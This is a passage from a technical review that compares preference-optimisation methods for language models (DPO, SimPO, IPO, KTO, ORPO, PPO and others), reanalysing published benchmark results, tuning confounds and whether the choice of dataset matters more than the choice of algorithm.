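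PPO was again searched less thoroughly than DPO, because the team trained the reward model only once and didn't try to improve it. They say that more tuning could well have raised PPO's scores. They chose DPO because it needed far less machine time. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two servers and a DPO run about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference. They kept PPO for the final stage, where a program checks the answers instead of a reward model.

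Length-normalised DPO was chosen for the preference stage because it had the best score in the earlier table and was simple and fast to run. The final 8B model was trained with a beta of 5 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for one pass through the data. Its average score rose 4.1 points, from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO. This confirms that the loss works on the mixture, but another loss might have raised the score as much.

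The team also used length-normalised DPO to choose the mixture. They trained models on many combinations of datasets and kept the combination with the best results, so they could have rejected data that would have suited SimPO or PPO better. *ActiveUltraFeedback* found that the best data can depend on the training method. Length-normalised DPO therefore has an advantage in any comparison of losses on the Tülu 3 mixture.

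The learning-rate tests on the 70B model show that comparing mixtures at a single learning rate can easily produce a false ranking. With the same model and loss, an earlier mixture beat the final one by 72.7 to 71.1 at $5 \times 10^{-7}$, but the final mixture won by 74.4 to 71.2 at $2 \times 10^{-7}$. A team that tested only the higher rate would have kept the wrong mixture. The ranking of two losses could also reverse when the learning rate changes.

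### A wider search for SimPO

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, gave SimPO a much better chance to perform well. They mainly asked whether a model can learn from pairs of mediocre responses when one is better than the other. Using the Tülu 3 prompts, they had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They used model size as a proxy for quality instead of having the responses rated, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the resulting labels.

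They trained the finished SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B on these pairs, first with DPO and then with SimPO. For SimPO they searched a grid of two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of beta and margin, which makes 32 settings. The scores on 11 tests were:

| Test | Starting checkpoint | DPO | SimPO | DPO's lead over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 1.6 |
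| PopQA (knowledge) | 29.6 | 31.7 | 31.1 | 0.6 |
| MATH | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 1.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.2 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 7.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 0.8 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 69.2 | 69.4 | 70.6 | −1.2 |
| DROP (reasoning) | 61.2 | 62.0 | 61.4 | 0.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.7 | 57.9 | −0.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 | −1.6 |
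| HumanEval+ (coding) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 | −0.9 |
| Average | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.4 | 1.0 |

SimPO improved the checkpoint by 5.2 points on average, whereas the better SimPO run in the Tülu 3 table made its checkpoint 2.8 points worse. The data and the checkpoint both changed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to tuning. But every learning rate in the new grid was lower than the one Lambert and colleagues used, and the improvement is consistent with the suspicion that their SimPO settings were poor.

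DPO still finished ahead, but 70% of its lead comes from AlpacaEval 2. Without that benchmark, its average lead falls from 1.0 point to 0.3. SimPO loses to DPO by 7.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 here, although it beat DPO on that benchmark in all four of Meng and colleagues' original settings.

Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later model family, measured how much scores vary across repeated evaluations of the same model. The standard deviation, averaged over 14 models, was 1.2 points on AlpacaEval, 0.9 on IFEval and less than 0.3 on MMLU and MATH. By that standard, DPO's leads on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and MATH are well outside the noise, but its lead on IFEval is not. These figures don't include the variation that retraining would add.

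However, the DPO in this comparison was the length-normalised version, which, like SimPO, divides by length. Geng and colleagues adopted it because Lambert and colleagues had recommended it. The result is therefore evidence against replacing length-normalised DPO with SimPO, but it does not show whether SimPO would have beaten the standard DPO that Meng and colleagues used.

DPO also had an advantage. After finding its best settings, Geng and colleagues trained it with five random seeds and kept the best run, a step they don't describe for SimPO. This could explain the whole one-point gap only if the 11-test average varied between seeds with a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 points. Smaller variation could still explain part of the gap.

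The weak-model pairs are also unusual in that their rejected responses are longer on average than their chosen ones (777 tokens against 709), probably because the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. In the Tülu 3 mixture, the two kinds of response are almost equally long. Geng and colleagues ran SimPO only on the weak-model pairs, so their results don't show whether its deficit on AlpacaEval 2 would also appear after training on the Tülu 3 mixture.

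### What later open models used

A team's choice of loss is weak evidence that it is the best one. The team may have picked it because their software supports it, because an earlier project used it, or because it takes little compute. Even a small published comparison is stronger evidence.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the release post for a 3-billion-parameter model, says the team chose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) over DPO. It mentions better results in internal tests but gives no numbers. The team used APO-Zero, one of the pointwise methods in the study by Gorbatovski and colleagues. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, which introduced APO, argues that a loss works better when it gives more control over how the model changes during training.

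Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* later described the test behind this choice. The team compared losses on Tülu 3's dataset of prompts with explicit constraints. SmolLM3 can answer directly or reason at length first, so they also made pairs for its reasoning mode, using Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. After one pass through the data, APO-Zero raised the SFT checkpoint's IFEval score by 15 to 20 points and had the best overall results on tests of other skills.

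Hugging Face compared losses on data other than UltraFeedback, and its winner, APO-Zero, differs from the winner on UltraFeedback. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, APO-Zero scored 3.7 points below DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The studies used different models, data and benchmarks, and any of these could explain the change. Tuning could too, because Hugging Face searched over learning rate and beta after choosing APO-Zero. Like Lambert and colleagues, Hugging Face picked its loss on one dataset and trained the final model on another, in its case a broader set of 169,000 pairs.

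Olmo 3 returned to DPO. For its reasoning models, Ai2 built 200,000 pairs using the same two Qwen3 models as Hugging Face, following the idea that the gap in quality between the two responses in a pair matters most. *Olmo 3* describes searches over learning rate and dataset size, all using DPO. In the 32B reasoning model, this stage raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 66.2 to 70.7, and lowered IFEval from 83.9 to 80.6. These figures compare DPO with SFT alone, so they can't be used to rank DPO against its variants.

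Some of the apparent agreement on length-normalised DPO comes from papers reusing the default from *Tülu 3*, which adds no independent support to the eleven runs in the Tülu 3 table. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets and uses length-normalised DPO throughout, citing the recommendation in *Tülu 3*. It sets beta to 5 for seven of its eight models, including SmolLM3, whose own developers had preferred APO. It also describes DPO as inherently length-normalised, but the original formula is not. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same loss and beta on the official preference mixture of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, but uses standard DPO in other experiments.

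A DPO run may fail for reasons other than the loss. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO training on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The first attempt left the model less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, although the same recipe had not done this to an ordinary model. The developers suspected the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks, which they had configured for much higher learning rates. After they switched these mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's responses and preserved its reasoning. A comparison made before this fix would have ranked DPO below no preference training.

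The SFT checkpoint matters in a similar way. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026), a talk about bringing this research into Olmo 3, describes a case in which the weaker of two SFT checkpoints produced a much stronger model than the other after DPO. Teams usually keep improving their SFT stage while they test preference methods, so the loss that works best on an early checkpoint may not be the best for the final one.

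## Does the order change on reasoning data and with model size?

The order changes on reasoning data and with model size. However, the largest change reported so far, SimPO's move from last place to first, is probably due more to training settings and scoring than to size. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answers. Solutions with the right answer can serve as chosen responses and those with a wrong answer as rejected responses, and the same check can grade the trained model. The tests range from school word problems in GSM8K to competition problems in MATH.

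### One codebase, four model sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All the methods ran in OXRL, a codebase where the offline methods differ only in their loss, which removes a common reason for conflicting results. The models generated the preference pairs themselves from GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. SFT, included for comparison, used the dataset's own solutions.

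These are the percentages of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that each model answered correctly in the required format:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

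The preference methods therefore rank as follows:

- 0.5B: IPO, DPO, KTO, SimPO
- 1.5B: IPO, KTO, DPO, SimPO
- 3B: KTO, DPO, SimPO (without IPO)
- 7B: SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO

Between 1.5B and 7B, SimPO moves three places, IPO and KTO two each, and DPO one, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(3^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 1^2)}{4 \times 15} = -0.8$$

Only 4 of the 24 possible orders disagree with the original this strongly, so a random order would do so one time in six. IPO beats KTO at every model size where both were tested, although Li calls the reversal complete.

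The order of IPO and DPO also changes with model size. IPO leads by 0.5 points at 0.5B and 3.2 at 1.5B, then trails by 2.5 at 7B. Each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.4 points from the choice of test problems, so the 0.5B lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The 1.5B lead is better supported, because all three of IPO's runs beat all three of DPO's.

### SimPO's settings

In the OXRL runs, Li used SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, or five times beta. Meng and colleagues used betas of at least 2.0, and in their four main models the margin was between 0.12 and 0.8 times beta.

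That ratio sets how far apart SimPO tries to push the two responses. The expression inside its sigmoid reaches zero when

$$\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l) = \gamma/\beta$$

With a margin-to-beta ratio of 5, the chosen solution's tokens must become, on average, $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the rejected solution's. Meng and colleagues used a beta of 2.5 and a margin of 1.4 for Llama-3-Instruct, which gives a factor of only 1.75.

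As with ORPO, training with a low beta keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already orders correctly. When the gap in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses grows from 0 to 1, the weight on a pair falls from 0.80 to 0.25 with the Llama-3-Instruct settings, but only from 0.62 to 0.60 with the OXRL settings.

These settings are more likely than model size to explain SimPO's poor scores on the small models, as with its last place on TL;DR in the study by Lu and colleagues. But SimPO came first at 7B with the same beta and margin, so something else must have changed.

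LoRA is one possible explanation. Li updated all the weights in the main runs up to 3B but used LoRA at 7B. SimPO ranked much higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in Zhao and colleagues' emotional-support runs, and LoRA could have had the same effect in Li's 7B runs.

Li checked for this by training 3B models with both methods. SimPO scored 6.9 with each, and the choice of method made only a small difference to the SFT and DPO scores, so Li concludes that model size caused the reversal.

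The 3B models are a poor test of this, however. Before training, the 3B model answered 62.9% of the problems correctly if any answer format was accepted, but only 10.7% in the required format, so scores that require the format mostly measure formatting at this size. When any format was accepted, training lowered the score from 62.9% to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO.

The LoRA scores for SFT (18.04) and SimPO (6.90) also match the original full fine-tuning scores to two decimal places. Two different training procedures would be unlikely to produce such a close match. Full fine-tuning at 7B would settle the question, but Li did not have the hardware for it.

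### Two ways to score the same answers

Answer format also affects the ranking at 7B:

| Method | Required format | Any format |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

When any format is accepted, SimPO falls from first to last of the four preference methods, and DPO ranks first. Li attributes SimPO's higher strict score to unusually good formatting.

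But a more lenient rule should find fewer correct answers only if it sometimes extracts the wrong number, which can happen when a model keeps writing after giving its answer. In that case, the strict score is fairer to SimPO and the lenient score is fairer to the other methods. If we use each method's higher score, SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, well within the noise.

Each 7B score also comes from effectively a single run. A bug in the code fed the training data in the same order regardless of the random seed, so repeated runs produced identical models. After fixing it, Li retrained the 1.5B models with three seeds and some 3B models with one or two, but did not retrain the 7B models.

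At 1.5B, the fix lowered SimPO's score from 43.4 to an average of 38.7, and KTO's three runs scored between 48.9 and 53.2. Variation of that size at 7B could reverse the order of any two adjacent methods in the ranking.

SimPO's last place at 1.5B holds up under these checks, though only for SimPO with a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5, but its first place at 7B does not. The swap between IPO and DPO is more likely to be a real effect of model size, because DPO leads at 7B under both scoring rules. However, that lead comes from one run per method, and LoRA could have caused it.

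### Twenty variants and the problem of lucky winners

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds per method, and compared each variant with DPO. The p-value in the table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Average on GSM8K | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
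| IPO | 52.4 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO had the highest average of all twenty. In a test of ORPO alone, a p-value of 0.013 would normally count as significant, because it is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But that threshold allows a false alarm in one test out of twenty, and this study ran 19 tests. If every variant were exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

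$$1 - 0.95^{19} = 0.62$$

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes $0.05/19 = 0.0026$, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. ORPO's p-value is five times this threshold, so it does not pass. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO, and it performs worse.

This doesn't show that the variants are equally good. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its average is uncertain by about one point. With that much variation, ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass. These figures contradict Li's statement that the design could reliably detect a one-point difference.

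Twelve of the twenty methods ended training with exactly the same loss in all five runs, which suggests that the seed fault affected them too. Yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds, which is hard to explain if the training was identical. The p-values are reliable only if the five runs were independent.

Li estimates that the choice of loss makes a difference of about one point. The table of variants doesn't support an estimate that small, since the averages range from 41.7 to 53.9 even without SimPO. Each variant also had only one setting, so poor tuning could explain some of the low scores. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown any of these variants to beat DPO on this task. A developer with no time for tuning can reasonably start with DPO, but ORPO deserves a larger test.

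ORPO's lead may come mainly from its SFT term. Plain SFT scored 54.4 in the main comparison at this model size, slightly higher than ORPO's score here.

### From school problems to competition problems

The 1.5B models' scores span 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on MATH. On GSM8K, they range from 38.7 for SimPO to 58.0 for the reinforcement learning method SGRPO, with SFT, DPO and KTO in between. On MATH, all five models score between 26.50 and 27.04.

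MATH has 5,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. SimPO ranks second and DPO last, but the scores are too close for the order to be informative. SimPO's normal score does show that its failure on GSM8K was not a general loss of mathematical ability.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the kind of task used in training. That fits the results, including a spread of only 0.47 points on three tests of science and common sense. But none of these models trained on the competition problems in MATH. The experiment shows that gains on school problems didn't carry over to competition problems, and the methods might still differ greatly if trained on the latter.

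### Pairs made by corrupting digits

The earlier *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) instead built its pairs from single steps of GSM8K's worked solutions. The prompt was the question plus the steps so far, and the chosen response was the correct next step. The rejected response was that same step with its digits replaced at random, so "48/2 = 24 clips" might become "32/4 = 19 clips".

They trained Falcon2-11B, first with SFT on the correct steps and then with each preference method:

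| Method | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.4 |
| DPO | 58.9 |
| IPO | 56.4 |
| ORPO | 55.4 |
| KTO | 54.6 |

Lahlou and colleagues tuned each method separately but searched more hyperparameters for DPO. They varied the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and beta for DPO, but only beta for IPO and KTO. Both kept DPO's learning rate, which was probably too low for KTO. The settings were also chosen by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which favours DPO because it had the widest search. DPO's lead over IPO is 2.5 points, about 1.3 times its standard error.

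ORPO's score is weak evidence of how well the method works. Of the three learning rates tried, the best was $10^{-8}$, which is so small that training hardly changes the model. This explains why ORPO and SFT have the same score. The other two rates, $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and $8 \times 10^{-6}$, differ by a factor of 100, and ORPO's best learning rates in a later study, described below, mostly fall between them.

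DPO, IPO and KTO finish in the same order on the 11B model here as in the OXRL runs at 7B, but in a different order from the OXRL runs at 1.5B. This weakly supports an effect of model size. The 7B and 11B runs both used LoRA, which could also explain the match, and three methods would match by chance one time in six.

### Other mathematics comparisons disagree at similar sizes

If size determined the order, studies of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters should agree. They don't. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ORPO, DPO and SimPO on four sets of about 1,100 to 1,600 pairs. The problems came from one collection, and a reward model picked the best correct solution and the most convincing wrong one. The sets differ in how the model generated its solutions:

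- ordinary sampling;
- a prompt that asks the model to reason and then reflect;
- tree search, which explores several lines of solution and keeps the most promising;
- Diversified-ThinkSolve (DTS), which first lists five approaches and then solves the problem with each.

They tuned each method on each set. The table shows the best scores:

| Source of pairs | GSM8K: ORPO | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: SimPO | MATH: ORPO | MATH: DPO | MATH: SimPO |
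|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 77.6 | 77.6 | 80.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Reflection | 77.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 50.4 |
| Tree search | 79.0 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| DTS | 77.2 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 52.0 |

On GSM8K, ORPO trails SimPO by 6.0 points with the DTS pairs but leads it by 1.0 with the tree-search pairs. The starting model is the same in both cases and the 7-point shift is about three times its standard error, so this is the clearest sign in these studies that changing the reasoning data alone can reorder the methods. The MATH scores come from only 500 problems, and chance could explain all the differences between methods on that test.

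SimPO was also less stable across epochs than DPO. Dokmeci and colleagues trained for five epochs and reported the best one. With the reflection pairs, SimPO scored 77.6 on GSM8K at its best epoch but averaged 53.0 over the five. With the tree-search pairs, its best score was 78.0 and its average was 59.7. DPO's average stayed within about 3 points of its best on both sets. A developer who can't check every epoch would be safer with DPO on such data.

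*MDPO* (2025) likewise puts SimPO ahead of DPO on GSM8K and MATH. But DPO beat SimPO in Gorbatovski and colleagues' mathematics runs.

The order of IPO and DPO varies as well. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. Across five competition-level tests, IPO averaged 43.1 and DPO 41.0, the reverse of the order in the OXRL runs at 7B. Most of IPO's lead comes from two tests, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Sun and colleagues designed their new loss to fix a fault in DPO, so they had little reason to look for DPO's best settings.

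DPO's performance on mathematics varies enough to change its ranking. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) reports that ordinary DPO on whole solutions lowered GSM8K scores for three of four starting models, in one case from 88.3 to 27.3. Almost any variant would beat DPO in a comparison that included a run like the last one.

### Up to 70 billion parameters

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, provide a rare comparison on much larger models. They repeatedly sampled solutions to competition-style problems, labelled them by their final answers and trained on the result. Their version of DPO adds an SFT term. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH:

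| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, round 1 | Llama 3.1 8B, round 3 | Llama 3.1 70B, round 1 | Llama 3.3 70B, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.4 | 53.4 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 58.2 | 55.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| KTO | 56.2 | 60.6 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| SimPO | 55.8 | – | – | – |
| IPO | 52.6 | – | – | – |

After one round, DPO leads KTO by 2.0 points at 8B. KTO leads by 1.2 points on Llama 3.1 70B, and the two tie on Llama 3.3 70B. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results don't establish that model size affects the order.

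Further training matters more. By the third round at 8B, KTO has overtaken DPO and leads by 5.2 points. Each method generated its own data after the first round, so KTO's lead could come from training on better solutions as well as from its loss function.

All the methods used a beta of 0.1, which may have worsened the results of SimPO and IPO. SimPO still improved on its starting model, so a low beta doesn't always stop it from working.

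The studies in earlier sections also disagree on whether the order changes with model size. In Hong and colleagues' tests on small OPT models, ORPO overtook DPO as model size increased. But in Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests on mathematics, the order of the pairwise methods hardly changed between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues did not run IPO or SimPO at 70 billion parameters, so the evidence for those two methods stops at 14 billion.

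## Does the choice of dataset matter more than the choice of algorithm?

The dataset matters far more than the algorithm in the most direct comparison, by Ivison and colleagues. They trained one model on five datasets with both DPO and PPO, and the choice of dataset accounts for about 96% of the variation in the average scores. But the study includes none of the DPO variants, so it can't show that the dataset matters more than, for example, the choice between DPO and SimPO. The percentage also depends heavily on which datasets, algorithms and tests are included.

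### DPO on fourteen datasets

Ivison and colleagues started from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Llama 2, and released the resulting models as Tülu 2.5. They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting UltraFeedback's two labellings separately. Eleven benchmarks, grouped into six skills, measured the results, and each skill has equal weight in the average. The last column here recalculates the average without safety:

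| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect ratings | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 | 54.8 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 158,530 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| HelpSteer | people | 9,270 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| StackExchange | web votes | 500,000 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
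| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Orca pairs | AI | 12,859 | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| SHP-2 | web votes | 500,000 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| PRM800k | people | 6,949 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | AI | 19,465 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | people | 9,686 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | people | 20,465 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | people | 34,269 | 51.5 | 50.2 |

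The averages span 9.5 points, but nine of the 14 lie within 1.9 points of each other. The two Chatbot Arena datasets account for almost half of the range, and their averages are low only because of their safety scores. The starting model scored 91.8 on safety, and training on these datasets lowered that to 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers who vote on Chatbot Arena tend to prefer more toxic responses. If safety is left out of the average, the 2023 dataset rises from 13th place to fourth. A developer who handles safety in a separate stage could reasonably choose it over HH-RLHF.

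The number of pairs in a dataset explains little of its place in the ranking. HelpSteer comes within 0.1 points of HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth of the data. Ivison and colleagues point out that HelpSteer and UltraFeedback both collect separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and then average them, which seems to work better than asking for one overall judgement.

The dataset mainly affected how the models converse. The best datasets raised truthfulness and instruction-following scores by more than 8 points, while factual knowledge scores stayed within about a point regardless of dataset.

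### Splitting the variation into parts

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, cutting four to 60,908 pairs each and using all 20,465 pairs from Chatbot Arena 2023. PPO scored higher on all five, and a paired t-test on the differences gives a p-value of 0.04, so its overall advantage is probably real, though small.

The formula in the first section splits each score into an overall average $\mu$, an algorithm effect $a_m$, a dataset effect $b_d$ and an interaction $c_{m,d}$. The ten averages have a mean of 58.06. DPO's mean is 57.72 and PPO's is 58.40, so the algorithm effects are −0.34 and +0.34. The dataset effects range from −2.76 for Chatbot Arena to +3.54 for UltraFeedback. Adding the effects for PPO on UltraFeedback gives

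$$58.06 + 0.34 + 3.54 = 61.94$$

The model actually scored 62.2, and the remaining 0.26 is the interaction. Squaring the effects and adding them up over all ten models shows how much each part contributes:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{m,d}(s_{m,d}-\mu)^2}_{44.8} = \underbrace{2\sum_d b_d^2}_{43.1} + \underbrace{5\sum_m a_m^2}_{1.2} + \underbrace{\sum_{m,d} c_{m,d}^2}_{0.5}$$

The dataset therefore accounts for 96% of the variation, the algorithm for 3% and the interaction for 1%.

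These shares describe only ten models. UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, the best and worst datasets, account for more than 90% of the variation due to dataset. Without them, dataset choice still accounts for 91% of the variation, but the total variation falls from 44.8 to 2.6. A developer choosing among StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar would gain or lose at most 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.3 from the choice of algorithm.

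The shares of variation depend just as much on which algorithms are compared. If the second algorithm had scored 5 points below DPO on every dataset, about as far as SimPO fell behind the best length-normalised DPO run in the Tülu 3 tests, the algorithm would account for 59% of the variation and the dataset for 41%, even with the same datasets.

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important choice, followed by the algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and the prompts that PPO uses. In their main illustration, DPO on HH-RLHF raises the average score from 56.8 to 58.1, switching to UltraFeedback raises it to 61.0, and switching to PPO raises it to 62.2. Using a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion adds another 0.6.

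The dataset step adds 2.9 points here because it starts from HH-RLHF. It would add 1.8 if it started from Nectar, still more than the 1.2 from PPO, but only 0.7 if it started from UltraFeedback with the overall-score labels. A team that already has good data may therefore gain more from a better algorithm than from improving its data further.

### The algorithm matters more for coding and reasoning

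The same calculation for each skill gives a more mixed result. The table leaves out factual knowledge, where all ten scores are within 1.1 points of each other.

| Skill | Dataset | Algorithm | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| Safety | 89% | 2% | 9% |
| Truthfulness | 88% | 5% | 8% |
| Reasoning | 52% | 12% | 35% |
| Coding | 43% | 37% | 20% |

For coding, the algorithm matters almost as much as the dataset. PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. Training on Nectar with DPO lowered the model's coding score from 45.1 to 39.0, whereas PPO on the same data raised it slightly to 45.6.

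PPO's advantage in reasoning depends on the dataset. It led by 5.4 points on Nectar, tied on StackExchange and trailed by 1.0 on Chatbot Arena. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, which could explain part of the gain.

Lower truthfulness partly offsets PPO's higher coding and reasoning scores. PPO scored lower than DPO on truthfulness on every dataset except UltraFeedback (shown in the first section), with the largest loss, 8.0 points, on Nectar. Because gains in one skill cancel losses in another, the interaction nearly disappears from the overall average.

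PPO's 1.2-point lead over DPO on Chatbot Arena also depends on safety, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. DPO leads by 0.9 points on average across the other five skills, so if the average left out safety, PPO would win on four of the five datasets instead of all five.

### Repeated runs, settings and a second model

Each combination of dataset and algorithm was run only once, so the interaction also includes chance variation between runs. One clue to the size of this variation comes from a test of faster PPO training, where Ivison and colleagues list a model with the same set-up as their PPO model on UltraFeedback. Its average is 61.7 instead of 62.2.

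If these are separate runs, a difference of 0.5 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35 points per run. That much noise alone would produce an interaction of about 0.5 in the calculation above, which is what the ten averages show. Two runs give only a rough estimate, but the 1% interaction could easily be chance. The dataset effects are much too large to be explained by this noise.

Scores on individual skills may vary more than the average. When Ivison and colleagues cut StackExchange from 500,000 pairs to 60,908, DPO's average fell by only 1.1 points, but truthfulness dropped from 67.4 to 56.2. Either the extra pairs matter a lot for truthfulness or the score is unstable. Either way, it is risky to read much into a 2-point difference between DPO and PPO on that skill.

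Tuning could have widened the gaps between datasets. Ivison and colleagues tuned their settings only on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used the same settings on every dataset, so the others might have scored higher with settings of their own. But this can't explain UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF of 3.2 points with DPO and 4.3 with PPO, since both datasets were used for tuning.

They also repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, using UltraFeedback and the settings from the 13B model. The text describes DPO as performing better than PPO, but the results table shows the opposite:

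| Training | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.2 | 42.6 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 71.4 | 50.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 69.6 | 56.0 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 72.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model and remixed prompts | 62.4 | 53.0 | 58.9 |

With the smaller reward model, PPO leads DPO by 0.8 points, and the lead comes from instruction-following. On truthfulness, DPO leads by 1.8 points, whereas PPO led by 2.2 on the 13B model, also trained on UltraFeedback. The ranking on truthfulness therefore also depends on the starting model.

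The last row shows how much a change of data can lower scores when the algorithm stays the same. Ivison and colleagues added mathematics and coding prompts to the set that PPO trains on. This lowered the average by 0.4 points on the 13B model but by 6.9 on Llama 3, mainly because Llama 3's reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, writes in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the team had less success with PPO on other base models than on Llama 2.

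### Does the claim cover DPO variants?

Lambert makes the broader claim in Interconnects that variants of the algorithm normally differ by less than popular datasets do. Lambert calls this an "in-between-the-lines" finding of the study by Ivison and colleagues, but they could not have tested it because they ran only DPO and PPO. They left the variants out, saying that earlier comparisons had found them largely similar. One of those comparisons, by Saeidi and colleagues, did find sharp differences between variants when training started from a raw base model.

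Comparing the 9.5-point range between datasets with SimPO's lead over DPO, which was 3.8 to 6.4 points in the original comparison by Meng and colleagues, does not test the claim, because the two figures are on different scales. The range is in the Tülu 2.5 average, which covers six skills, while SimPO's lead is on AlpacaEval 2 alone, one of three benchmarks for one of those skills. AlpacaEval 2 therefore has a weight of one eighteenth in the average, and a gain of 6.4 points on it would raise the average by less than 0.4.

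There is the same mismatch for PPO, which beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over the five datasets, but by only 0.7 points overall. A gap between variants on a chat benchmark will look larger than a gap between datasets on a broad average, even if changing the variant matters as much as changing the dataset.

A better test would compare several variants on several datasets using the same measure. Spangher and colleagues came close with their summary and dialogue tasks. Across their seven direct methods, the choice of method accounts for 64% of the variation in win rates, the interaction between method and dataset for 26%, and the dataset for 9%.

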